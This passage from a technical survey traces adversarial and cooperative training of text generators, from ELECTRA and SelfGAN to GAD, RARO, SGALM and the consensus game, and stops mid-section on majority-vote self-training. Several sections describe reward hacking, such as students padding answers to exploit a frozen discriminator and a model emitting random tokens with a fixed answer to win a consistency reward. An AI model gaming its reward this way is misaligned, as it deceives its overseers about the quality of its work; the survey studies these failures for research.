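The setup looks like a GAN, but the generator trains by maximum likelihood, earning its reward for predicting the right word whether or not the discriminator is fooled. Clark and colleagues also tried the adversarial alternative, rewarding the generator through REINFORCE, with a learned baseline, for increasing the discriminator's loss. This gives an unusually direct comparison, with generators of the same size doing the same task:

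| | Likelihood-trained generator | Adversarially trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words predicted correctly | 65% | 58% |
| Variety of replacements | Higher | Low, with most of the probability on one word |
| Resulting discriminator on GLUE | Better | Worse, though still ahead of BERT |

A score of 58% is respectable for a generator that was never told the right answers, but the adversarial reward brought no benefit to offset the lower accuracy. Clark and colleagues attributed the drop to the inefficiency of reinforcement learning when there are so many words to choose from. The generator's output also had little variety, the same failure that Caccia and colleagues had measured in language GANs. The result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary text generation, because this generator fills all the gaps at once, each independently of the others. To simplify the reward, the researchers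 also assumed that the discriminator's judgement of one replacement did not depend on the others.

Training is stable because the generator's objective doesn't depend on the discriminator, but this also means the generator isn't trained to find the discriminator's weak points. Generators a quarter to a half the size of the discriminator worked best, and larger ones, which set harder exercises, made the results worse. Clark and colleagues suspected that a strong generator forces the discriminator to use its capacity to model the generator instead of the language. Starting with a weak generator may also help. When they trained the generator fully before starting the discriminator from random weights, the discriminator sometimes learned only to give the most common answer.

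### SelfGAN: training on jointly written text

*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) returned to the original aim of improving the generator. Its method, SelfGAN, starts with the observation that text chosen with a discriminator's help is usually better than text the generator writes alone. It makes that better text the generator's new training target. Starting from a pretrained generator, the program repeats these steps for each input, such as a news article to summarise:

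1. The generator and discriminator together produce an output.
2. The generator trains on this output by maximum likelihood, exactly as if a person had written it.
3. The discriminator trains to tell the human summary from the jointly produced one.

SelfGAN uses the discriminator's scores to choose which summaries to train on, not as rewards, so near-zero scores don't shrink the updates. If two candidate summaries score 0.001 and 0.006, SelfGAN can choose the second and train on it at full strength. During fine-tuning, human summaries influence the generator only through the discriminator's choices, so a good summary isn't penalised merely for differing from the one a journalist wrote.

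The joint writing in step 1 can use any method that combines the two networks. A simple one generates several complete texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Another lets the discriminator rerank unfinished candidates after every word, but may find that all of them have become hopeless by the middle of the sentence. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* therefore introduced Coop-MCTS, based on the Monte Carlo tree search that game-playing programs use. Before committing to a word, the program explores a tree of possible continuations. At each branch it follows the word with the highest value of

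Q + c · π · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the best discriminator score found so far among continuations of that word, π is the generator's probability for the word, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that branch, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried "flows" nine times, with π = 0.6 and Q = 0.3, and has never tried "runs", with π = 0.3 and Q = 0. The values are 0.48 for "flows" and 0.90 for "runs", so the search tries "runs" next. After a set number of tries, the program writes the word it has tried most often.

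An opening gets the best score among its completions instead of the average because the discriminator is more reliable on longer text. If a long text looks human, its opening must have been acceptable. A good opening can still lead to a bad ending, so one bad ending shouldn't count against the opening.

*To Beam Or Not To Beam* reports that SelfGAN, with T5-small as the generator, outperformed maximum likelihood on summarisation and question writing and reached state-of-the-art results. Because the method searches for text that a discriminator scores highly, a high discriminator score would be weak evidence of quality. The evaluation therefore included a second discriminator, which was trained on the outputs of all the systems and which none of them used for training or generation. This precaution is sensible, but the second discriminator may make some of the same errors as the first, since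 it began as a copy. The search was also slow. Training took 26 hours for summarisation, compared with 2 for maximum likelihood, and 6 hours for question writing, compared with half an hour.

SelfGAN is only partly cooperative. The discriminator is still trained to detect the generator's faults, and the tree search still looks for text that the discriminator accepts. The adversarial search now selects the training text instead of being part of the generator's training objective. SelfGAN therefore keeps some of the pressure to find errors that is absent in CoT, and its discriminator trains on whatever the search finds. But the search can only choose among words that the generator already rates as likely, so it will not find a good phrase to which the generator assigns almost no probability.

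### A guarantee of convergence and what it assumes

*Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) developed the same approach further and claimed a theoretical guarantee that it converges. In its idealised form, the discriminator reweights the generator's distribution, and the generator then learns the result:

q_new(Y) = q(Y) · D(Y) / Z

Here D is the ideal discriminator, p/(p + q). In the earlier language, the one junk sentence has a real frequency of 1%. If the generator produces it 30% of the time, the discriminator gives it a score of 0.03 and the good sentences 0.59. The generator then produces junk 2.3% of the time after one round, 1.4% after two, and 1.2% after three.

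A little algebra shows that this works in general. Substituting the ideal discriminator into the update gives

p(Y)/q_new(Y) = Z · (p(Y)/q(Y) + 1)

The difference between any two sentences' ratios is therefore multiplied by Z in each round. Z is the average score of generated text, which is at most one half for an ideal discriminator, so the differences at least halve. Once the differences disappear, all the ratios are equal. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the common ratio must be 1, which means the generator matches the real distribution.

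The argument requires an ideal discriminator in every round and a generator flexible enough to learn the reweighted distribution exactly. The initial generator must also give some probability to every text that people might write, because multiplying zero by a score leaves it at zero. These assumptions are about as idealised as those of the 2014 proof for GANs. The method is practical because each step has a workable approximation, though the guarantee doesn't cover these approximations. The full method uses neural networks for both roles, trains the discriminator on every prefix so that it can guide unfinished text, and approximates sampling from the reweighted distribution with a guided search.

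*Enhancing Text Generation with Cooperative Training* (2023) gives another reason to expect cooperative training to be more stable than GAN training. If a generator matches real text perfectly, even the best discriminator can do no better than chance, and any further update based on its feedback moves the generator away from that match. A GAN would therefore be unstable even at the optimum, whereas cooperating networks usually improve each other.

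This argument separates the two approaches less cleanly than it seems to. When an ideal discriminator gives every text a score of one half, the average policy gradient is zero, and the generator changes only because of sampling noise. A cooperative generator in the same position trains on its own unweighted samples, so its gradient is also zero on average, with the same kind of noise. The case for cooperation is stronger earlier in training, when the discriminator is overconfident or wrong. SeqGAN's updates then become tiny or follow the discriminator's errors, while SelfGAN trains on a complete text to which the generator itself assigned a reasonable probability.

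## Adversarial rewards in training large language models, 2024–2026

While researchers were turning discriminators into helpers, developers of large language models adopted a final stage of training that looks a lot like SeqGAN. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then trains by policy gradient to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, pointed out that the parts correspond to those of a GAN:

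| | Language GAN | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the text | Generator | Policy |
| Scores the text | Discriminator | Reward model |
| Scorer learns from | Real and generated text | Human preferences between answers |
| Scorer while the writer trains | Keeps updating | Usually frozen |

A frozen reward model has been trained only on answers from an early version of the policy. The policy can drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons, which is known as reward hacking, and the reward model will not adapt. SeqGAN's generator had the same problem when it took a hundred steps between discriminator updates. A discriminator that keeps training can learn to give the new answers lower scores. It also needs no human comparisons, only a supply of good text, because its training assumes that this text is better than whatever the generator writes.

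### SPIN: a model against its previous version

SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), relies on that assumption but has no separate discriminator. According to Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, the model answers the prompts in a dataset, then trains to make the dataset's answers more probable and its own less probable. It repeats the process with fresh answers.

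SPIN is adversarial because each version of the model trains against text from the version before. After a round of training, the new model gives real answers more probability than the old one did, and gives the old model's answers less. The ratio of the two models' probabilities can therefore discriminate between real and generated answers, like the discriminator Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used in their proof. In the next round the new model writes the answers, which should be harder to tell from real ones. If they followed the same distribution as the real answers, the updates that raise the probability of real answers and those that lower the probability of generated ones would cancel on average. Unlike a GAN's generator, however, SPIN's model never gets a reward for an answer that passes as real.

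Wu and colleagues object that SPIN treats every generated answer as inferior. If the prompt asks for 15% of 80 and the dataset's answer is "12", SPIN lowers the probability of the reply "10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 12", even though it is correct. In their tests with a three-billion-parameter model, SPIN raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 68.0% to 69.3% and lowered it on Python programming from 72.4% to 71.2%. These changes are about as large as the stated margins of error, and Wu and colleagues invented a rival method, so the results are weak evidence of how good SPIN is.

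### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research returned to separate generator and discriminator networks, which they used for distillation. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text, the student can't copy its probabilities, so it is usually trained by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) instead uses the student as the generator and the teacher's answers as the real text.

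The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, y* from the teacher and y from the student:

V(D, G) = E(−log σ(D(y*) − D(y)))

Here σ is the logistic function. The discriminator lowers V by scoring the teacher's answer above the student's, and the student raises V by earning a higher score. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 1, V is −log σ(1), or 0.31. If the student's score rises to 2, V rises to 0.69. Adding 10 to both scores leaves V unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. RLHF uses this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to train reward models on human preferences.

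As in SeqGAN, the generator learns by policy gradient. The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the student writes eight answers, and each answer's reward becomes

Aᵢ = (D(yᵢ) − mean) / standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the eight scores. The four scores used earlier, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.006, would become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The group's average thus serves as a baseline suited to that prompt, and tiny differences in score still give updates of a normal size. GRPO also limits how far a single update can go and penalises the student for drifting away from a reference model.

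Training has two stages:

1. For one pass through the data, train the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers. Alongside it, train the discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's.
2. For two more passes, sample eight answers to each prompt, update the student by GRPO, and update the discriminator on the same answers, each paired with the teacher's.

Most of the method's gain depends on the warm-up in stage 1. A student based on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 with the full method and 49.2 with ordinary distillation. Without the student's warm-up it scored 49.7, because the discriminator could separate the two sets of answers too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, no better than ordinary distillation.

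What GAD optimises is easiest to see with an ideal discriminator. Let p be the teacher's distribution over answers to a prompt and q the student's. Given one answer from each, a and b in unknown order, the probability that a is the teacher's is

p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a))

The discriminator reproduces this when D(y) equals log(p(y)/q(y)) plus any constant. The student's average reward over its own answers is then minus the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), plus that constant. Each policy-gradient step with the discriminator held fixed lowers this divergence, which Huszár had wanted generators to minimise in 2015.

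A toy experiment by Chi and colleagues fits this calculation. The teacher was a distribution with several peaks over ten outcomes, and the student could represent only a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood spread the curve over all the outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on a part it could match. Chi and colleagues consider this an advantage for a small student, which can't do everything its teacher does, although it also leaves out some of the teacher's behaviour.

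The main experiment used 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote its own answer to each test prompt and scored the student's answer against it. The table gives these scores and the average answer length in tokens. The teacher scored 51.7, with an average length of 329 tokens.

| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | GAD |
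|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 (339 tokens) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |

Every student scored highest when trained with GAD. On prompts from three other collections, ordinary distillation barely helped the 7B student or made it slightly worse, while GAD improved its score by 1 to 2.5 points. The student trained with ordinary distillation shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower, so it had apparently learned the teacher's phrasing more than its substance.

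### Frozen and updated discriminators

Chi and colleagues also directly compared a GAN with ordinary RLHF. They warmed up a student, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for training the student. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average length, and no longer resembled the teacher's. This did not happen when the discriminator kept training. Chi and colleagues describe GAD as stable over thousands of steps, although their standard run has about 2,400 steps, a third of which are warm-up.

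The mathematics predicts trouble with a frozen discriminator even if it starts out perfect. Like SeqGAN's generator, the student earns the most by always writing the highest-scoring answer while D stays fixed, and only the penalty for drift opposes this. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give the standard result for the best policy under such a penalty. With a reference model q₀ and a penalty of weight β, it is

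q(y) = q₀(y) · exp(D(y)/β) / Z

If the discriminator is ideal for q₀ and β is 1, this is the teacher's distribution, by the same correction that Deng and colleagues used in their residual model. But Chi and colleagues list a penalty weight β of 0.001 for their GRPO training. At that weight, an answer that scores 0.01 higher than another becomes 22,000 times more likely relative to it, whether or not the difference is real. (GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the exact figure.) The experiment therefore shows that updating the discriminator prevents reward hacking when the penalty is weak. A frozen discriminator with a much stronger penalty might have done better, though the student would have learned less.

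A larger discriminator did not help GAD. For the 3B student, replacing the 3B discriminator with a 7B one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7B student, moving to a 14B discriminator lowered it from 50.8 to 50.5. The 0.3-point drop is too small to mean much, but the 1.1-point drop cancels most of GAD's advantage over ordinary distillation. It also agrees with what SeqGAN users had found about discriminators that are too strong for their generators.

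### How much the GAD scores prove

Chi and colleagues also used the judge, GPT-4o, to select the models. They saved a version of each student every 50 steps and kept the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. The best of nearly fifty noisy scores tends to be somewhat too high. Both methods benefited, so this needn't favour GAD, but a difference of a point and a half deserves some caution.

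Length is a bigger concern. On the main test, GAD's Qwen students wrote answers that were 20 to 36% longer than before distillation, and GPT-4o had instructions to reward "level of detail". Some of GAD's gain may therefore come from a mild form of the extreme lengthening that occurred with the frozen discriminator. Length can't explain all of the gain, because on the Vicuna prompts, one of the other collections, the 7B student's score rose from 49.1 to 51.4 while its answers stayed almost the same length (502 tokens before GAD and 512 after).

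In almost every comparison with the original model or the one from ordinary distillation, human annotators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time. This is stronger evidence for GAD than the GPT-4o scores, though people may also like longer answers.

Neither judge would have noticed a loss of variety, because each saw one answer to a prompt at a time. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.8 and reported no measure of the diversity of the students' output. GAD's results don't rule out the possibility, suggested by the temperature sweeps of 2018, that ordinary distillation would have scored just as well at a lower temperature.

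### Learning to reason from expert answers

Since 2024, developers have improved models' reasoning by having them write out their working and then rewarding them when a program, called a verifier, confirms the final answer. Nobody can write a verifier for a poem or a financial analysis, so Cai and colleagues replaced it with a critic that learns from expert answers, in a method they call RARO.

Maximum likelihood runs into a real difficulty here. The dataset contains an expert's answer a to a question x but not the reasoning z that a model should write before giving it. The probability of the answer is a sum over every possible piece of reasoning:

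q(a | x) = Σ q(z | x) · q(a | x, z)

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had concluded that one might as well raise likelihood directly. This is impractical when the model reasons before it answers, because the likelihood of an answer is then a sum over all possible chains of reasoning, which has far too many terms to compute. Cai and colleagues derive their adversarial game as a way of approximately maximising this same likelihood.

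The critic sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the model, in either order. It reasons about them, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the model receives 1 if the critic picks the model's. For a tie, each receives a fixed reward between 0 and 1. In tests of several values on mathematics, 0.55 worked best for the critic and 0.6 for the model. With a tie reward of 0.55, the critic should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure.

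The tie option matters most when the model does well. If the model's answer is as good as the expert's, a critic that has to choose can only guess, so the reward is 0 or 1 at random. A tie gives a reward of 0.6 every time, which removes a source of noise that had affected GANs near their supposed optimum.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines four integers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems.

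| Task and model size | Maximum likelihood on expert answers | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

On DeepMath, the best of the other methods rewards the model's reasoning by how probable it makes the expert's answer. This method also relies on likelihood, and RARO beats it by four to eight points, which is some evidence that the critic does more than avoid the long sum. On Countdown, the model trained with the likelihood reward solved only 2.2% of the puzzles, compared with 2.0% for the starting model. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model's probabilities were too uninformative to learn from.

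The mathematics results may overstate how well the method works. Two correct answers to a problem usually agree, so a critic that holds the expert's answer can rely largely on checking whether the other one matches. On poetry, a harder test, the 7B model trained with RARO beat the expert's poem in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, compared with 5.9% for maximum likelihood and 1.2% before training.

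Removing any one of RARO's stabilising features lowered its accuracy. On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie option, to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers instead of pairs, and to 35.9% when it had to decide without reasoning first. Removing the replay buffer, a store of past answers that the critic keeps training on so that it doesn't forget old faults, lowered accuracy most, to 35.4%, which is no better than maximum likelihood. An updated discriminator can therefore also fail, by forgetting earlier faults as it learns the latest ones.

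### A discriminator beside a checkable answer

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator to supplement a verifier. Checking the final answer gives one bit of information about reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens, and the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt at it is wrong. SeqGAN had a similar difficulty because it gave one score to a whole sentence.

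Their program cuts the reasoning into slices of up to about 320 tokens. The discriminator, a smaller language model, writes a brief comment on each slice and labels it sound or unsound. The reasoner's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the fraction of slices labelled sound. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0.8 if eight of its ten slices are sound but only 0.2 if two are, so training can still favour the better attempt.

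The discriminator learns from two rewards. The first is the ordinary GAN objective of telling the reasoner's slices from those in reference solutions. The second rewards it when its verdicts on the slices agree with whether the final answer was correct. This counteracts a problem with the GAN objective, which alone would teach the discriminator to mark down a sound slice merely because the reasoner wrote it. The second reward is noisy, however, because good reasoning can end in a mistake and bad reasoning can reach the correct answer.

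The table gives the accuracy of a 7B model on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, as the researchers added each part.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an off-the-shelf critic, frozen | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With the tuned discriminator, frozen | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With the tuned discriminator, updated | 61.3 | 44.3 |

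Updating the discriminator raised scores by 2.7 percentage points on one year's contest and 2.3 on the other. Each contest has 30 problems, so each gain is less than one extra problem, though Liu and colleagues averaged over three training runs and ten attempts per run. The tuned discriminator had also learned its format from verdicts by OpenAI's o4-mini, so some of the benefit may come from that model's knowledge.

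The frozen discriminator did no visible harm here, unlike in GAD. The most likely reason is that the reasoner could not exploit the check on the final answer, and padding a solution with plausible slices would earn at most half the available reward. Training was also short, at 400 steps.

A second experiment removed the check, leaving the discriminator's verdicts as the reasoner's only reward, and the reasoner wrote only three slices. Accuracy on the 2024 contest was 57.7%, slightly above the 56.3% from rewarding final answers, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. The result is promising for tasks such as proofs, where no program can check the answer, but a model has the most to gain from fooling its discriminator when its whole reward comes from the discriminator.

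The same method can evidently transfer style as well as correctness. Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish the reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of another model, DeepSeek. They then used the discriminator to train the reasoner, without giving it any of Gemini's text. Human experts could tell the reasoner's work from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% afterwards.

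### SGALM: both roles in one model

SGALM, by Wu and colleagues, uses one language model as the generator, the discriminator and the final product. As the generator, the model is given four examples from the training set and writes a new one, including the question and answer. As the discriminator, it labels an example "Real" or "Fake", and the probability it assigns to "Real" is the score. Training alternates between updating the model to label examples correctly and updating it by policy gradient to write examples that it would label as real.

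| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | School mathematics | Science questions | Python programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 68.6 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| SGALM, generator updates only | 70.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 |
| SGALM | 72.7 | 53.0 | 75.1 |
| SGALM with two separate models | 72.7 | 51.7 | 76.3 |

The margins of error are between one and two points, so the gain on school mathematics is clear but the others are less certain. More than half of the school mathematics gain came without training the model to discriminate. Sharing one set of parameters did not consistently change accuracy, but it halved the resources needed.

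As in earlier text GANs, the model quickly became better at detecting generated examples than at producing convincing ones. Before training, it gave real and generated examples nearly the same score (0.99). After one round, it gave real ones more than 0.9 on average and generated ones less than 0.2. It scored unseen real examples as highly as the training examples, so it had not simply memorised the training set, but Wu and colleagues could find no obvious pattern that distinguished the generated ones. In a GAN with two networks, researchers can weaken the discriminator or train it less. SGALM instead rescales the scores within each batch, as MaliGAN did in 2017, so that the better generated examples still earn a positive reward.

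### Small GANs for data augmentation

Older kinds of language GANs are still used for data augmentation, where the generated text only has to help train a classifier. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, used one to generate toxic messages, because hate speech classifiers usually have too few toxic examples to train on. Large language models write better, but they tend to refuse to write abuse, and the abuse they do write is often mild.

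ToxiGAN has an LSTM generator for each type of toxic message, pretrained by maximum likelihood. Adversarial training alternates between making the generator's messages less similar in meaning to harmless ones and making the discriminator more likely to classify them as real. ToxiGAN uses a large language model only to write the harmless messages.

Li and colleagues replaced half of the training data in four collections with messages generated by ToxiGAN. A classifier based on BERT then averaged 46.7 on hate-F1, which combines the share of hateful messages it finds with the share of flagged messages that are hateful. It scored 44.0 when the missing half was not replaced, 45.6 with the best alternative method and 46.4 with the real messages restored. With a stronger classifier, ToxiGAN beat the best alternative by half a point. The gains are small, but people don't read these messages, so clumsy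 wording matters less than it did in 2018.

### What had changed since 2018

Pretrained language models gave adversarial training a much better starting point than the LSTMs of 2018 had. A pretrained model can produce a sensible attempt at most prompts, so some of its samples deserve a higher reward than others. The model doesn't have to be good at the task to begin with. RARO, for example, raised one model's score on Countdown from 2% to 54%. The discriminator can also draw on a language model's knowledge and reason before it classifies a sample.

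But starting from a strong model wasn't enough by itself. TextGAIL had also needed a limit on the size of each update, which GRPO provides along with a baseline for each prompt. GRPO's division by the standard deviation seems optional, since Cai and colleagues left it out.

Prompts may have made the biggest difference. Early language GANs tried to match the distribution of all news sentences at once, and a discriminator could reject a sentence on any grounds. With a prompt, the discriminator can compare two answers to the same question, so differences in topic no longer interfere. TextGAIL had beaten maximum likelihood only on tasks with a prompt. In GAD, the 3B student scored 48.9 when the discriminator compared pairs of answers and 47.9 when it judged each answer separately, close to the 47.5 from ordinary distillation. Without paired answers, RARO lost nearly four fifths of its advantage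 over maximum likelihood.

None of these studies tests the explanations separately or trains a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

### Variety within a prompt

Prompts also changed how a loss of variety appears. A model that has only one way of answering each question will still give a thousand different answers to a thousand different questions. The collapse that critics measured in 2018 would now appear only across several answers to the same question, so a test that samples one answer per question can't detect it.

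Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this, having measured the entropy of their reasoner's word choices. Unlike in the experiments of Caccia and colleagues, average entropy hardly changed, falling from 5.27% to 5.20%, while accuracy rose by seven points. This is an improvement on the older GANs, but it doesn't show that the reasoner still uses different methods on the same problem, since a model can vary its wording and follow the same plan every time.

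RARO provides less direct evidence that a model's outputs stayed varied. When the 1.5B model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic picked one by knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. Choosing among identical answers could not have raised accuracy, so the model was still producing both right and wrong answers to some problems. This test did not measure whether its poems varied.

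Wu and colleagues deny that SGALM suffers from mode collapse, but their evidence is mixed. Of the mathematics problems it generated, 28% began with "A bakery", 10% with "A bakery makes" and 1.25% with "A bakery makes cupcakes". They argue that the problems diverge as they get longer and that the untrained model showed a similar pattern. A comparison with the share of real problems that begin with "A bakery" would be more convincing.

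In a test similar to the reverse language-model score, a smaller model trained on the real problems alone reached 57.2% accuracy. Adding an equal number of SGALM's problems raised accuracy to 58.3%, and adding four times as many raised it to 59.7%. The largest set of problems from an ordinary prompted model lowered it to 54.3%. SGALM's problems were evidently varied enough to be useful, though the program had kept only the best eighth of them. The rise from 58.3% to 59.7% is about equal to the margin of error.

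For ToxiGAN, Li and colleagues use a two-dimensional map of the messages' meanings, which shows roughly where the generated messages lie but can't establish that they cover every kind of abuse. GAD has the largest gap between its claims and its measurements, because its objective favours leaving out some kinds of answer when the student can't match the teacher. Researchers could settle the matter by sampling many answers to each prompt from a GAD student and an ordinary student at several temperatures, then comparing their quality at equal diversity.

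## Rewarding agreement: the consensus game and oversight without labels, 2023–2026

The adversarial methods of 2024–2026 all learn from examples of good work, such as a teacher's answers in GAD or an expert's in RARO. For some questions nobody can supply examples, because people can neither answer the question nor reliably check an answer. Agreement-based oversight is an attempt to do without examples by treating agreement between several models, or between different roles of one model, as evidence that an answer is right.

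### The consensus game

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a game between a generator and a discriminator. The game builds on two ways of querying a language model. One is to ask for the most probable answer, and the other is to show the model a candidate answer and ask whether it is correct. The results sometimes conflict, so a model may reject its own answer.

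One language model plays both roles, with different prompts. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born, and the candidates include Honolulu and Nairobi. The game goes as follows:

1. The program tosses a coin to choose a signal, "correct" or "incorrect", and shows it only to the generator.
2. The generator picks one of the candidate answers.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the signal.
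4. If the guess is right, both players receive 1. Otherwise both receive 0.

Let G(y | v) be the probability that the generator picks answer y after signal v, and D(v | y) the probability that the discriminator guesses v after seeing y. Each player's expected payoff is

½ · Σ G(y | v) · D(v | y)

where the sum covers both signals and all the candidates.

The generator and discriminator have identical payoffs here, whereas the two networks in a GAN have opposite aims. Even after the signal "incorrect", the generator does best by picking an answer that the discriminator will recognise as incorrect. A GAN's discriminator has to work out where a text came from, but this one has to work out the result of a coin toss, which is independent of where Obama was born.

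If the generator uses Honolulu for "correct" and Nairobi for "incorrect", and the discriminator interprets them that way, both players win every time. They also do if both swap the two cities. Jacob and colleagues give this false convention as an example of a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If only the generator switched to the true convention, the discriminator would misread its answers and both would get nothing.

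Information about which answers are true therefore has to come from outside the payoff. Jacob and colleagues took it from the language model's original probabilities, which they rescaled and used as the players' starting policies. Each player incurs a penalty for moving away from its starting policy, equal to a weight λ times the KL divergence between its current policy and the starting one. The program then updates both policies 5,000 times, each in response to the other player's average behaviour so far.

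The convention the players settle on depends heavily on their starting policies. Suppose Honolulu and Nairobi are the only candidates, and both starting policies favour the right convention by 80% to 20%. With λ at 0.1, the value Jacob and colleagues used, the false convention is still an equilibrium, in which the generator picks Nairobi for "correct" about 96% of the time. The players avoid this equilibrium because both start with a lean towards Honolulu, and each update strengthens it until they agree on Honolulu more than 99% of the time. If both had started with a 60% lean towards Nairobi, the same updates would have led them to agree on Nairobi about 99% of the time.

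The main experiments used multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, a model with seven billion parameters had the following accuracy:

| How the program chose an answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Generator's original probabilities | 47.3 |
| Discriminator's starting policy | 42.7 |
| Generator's starting policy | 56.5 |
| Discriminator after the game | 58.3 |

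The game combined two unreliable sources into a better one, and its accuracy exceeded the 56.0% published for a model nine times the size. But most of the gain came from the generator's starting policy, which compares an answer's probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. This comparison alone raised accuracy by 9.2 points, and the game then added 1.8.

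Rewarding agreement can also make an accurate discriminator worse. On HHH, a set of 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, a larger model's discriminator was right 69.2% of the time before the game and 61.1% after it. The generator started at 60.2%, so the discriminator moved towards the weaker player. Accuracy rose to 70.6% with other penalty weights that held the discriminator closer to its starting policy, but someone without labels would not have known which player to trust more.

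### What follows from the change of payoff

Jacob and colleagues proposed the consensus game as a way to choose answers and did not compare it with adversarial training. Its implications for oversight are inferences from the two sets of payoffs.

A GAN's discriminator keeps training on real text, so the two networks can't converge on an arbitrary convention, such as treating nonsense as real. This also limits the generator to imitation. If 30% of people who answer a question repeat a popular misconception, a perfect GAN repeats it 30% of the time. The discriminator could also reject an answer better than any person has written, because it would look unusual.

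Agreement is evidence of truth to the extent that errors are independent. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. Each wrong answer comes up 10% of the time, so the most common answer among 32 attempts is almost always right. But if the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the most common answer is usually wrong. Two roles of one model share their training data and parameters, so they may make the same mistakes.

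The payoffs also determine whether training encourages the search for errors. Suppose a judge tends to accept any claim that comes with a precise date. A generator trained to fool the judge is rewarded for finding this weakness and inventing dates. A generator and judge rewarded for agreeing gain nothing by exposing a weakness they share. Even once the weakness is found, correcting the judge requires labeling the invented dates as wrong. A GAN can label its training texts automatically because its discriminator only has to identify where a text came from, but an overseer needs labels for whether the text is true.

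Agreement alone can be as incomplete a measure as quality alone was in the early tests of language GANs, because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. Unlike simpler agreement rewards, the consensus game partly guards against this through its coin toss. If the generator picks Honolulu after both signals, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and the payoff falls to one half.

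### Training on majority votes

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used such a reward to train a model on mathematics problems. For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions. The program treats the most common final answer as correct, gives a reward of 1 to every solution that reaches it and 0 to the rest, and updates the model by policy gradient. If 14 solutions give the answer 12, ten give 15 and the other eight are spread among other answers, the 14 solutions are rewarded even if the right answer is 15.

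This worked surprisingly well at first. On contest problems outside the training data, the model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with the true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy initially rose at the same rate, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed, while the model trained with true answers kept improving.

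The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy, because the reward depends only on consistency. SeqGAN's generator had a similar incentive, but the next discriminator update could correct it. With majority voting, the model's own answers determine the reward, so the reward shifts along with the model's errors.

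They tried three remedies:

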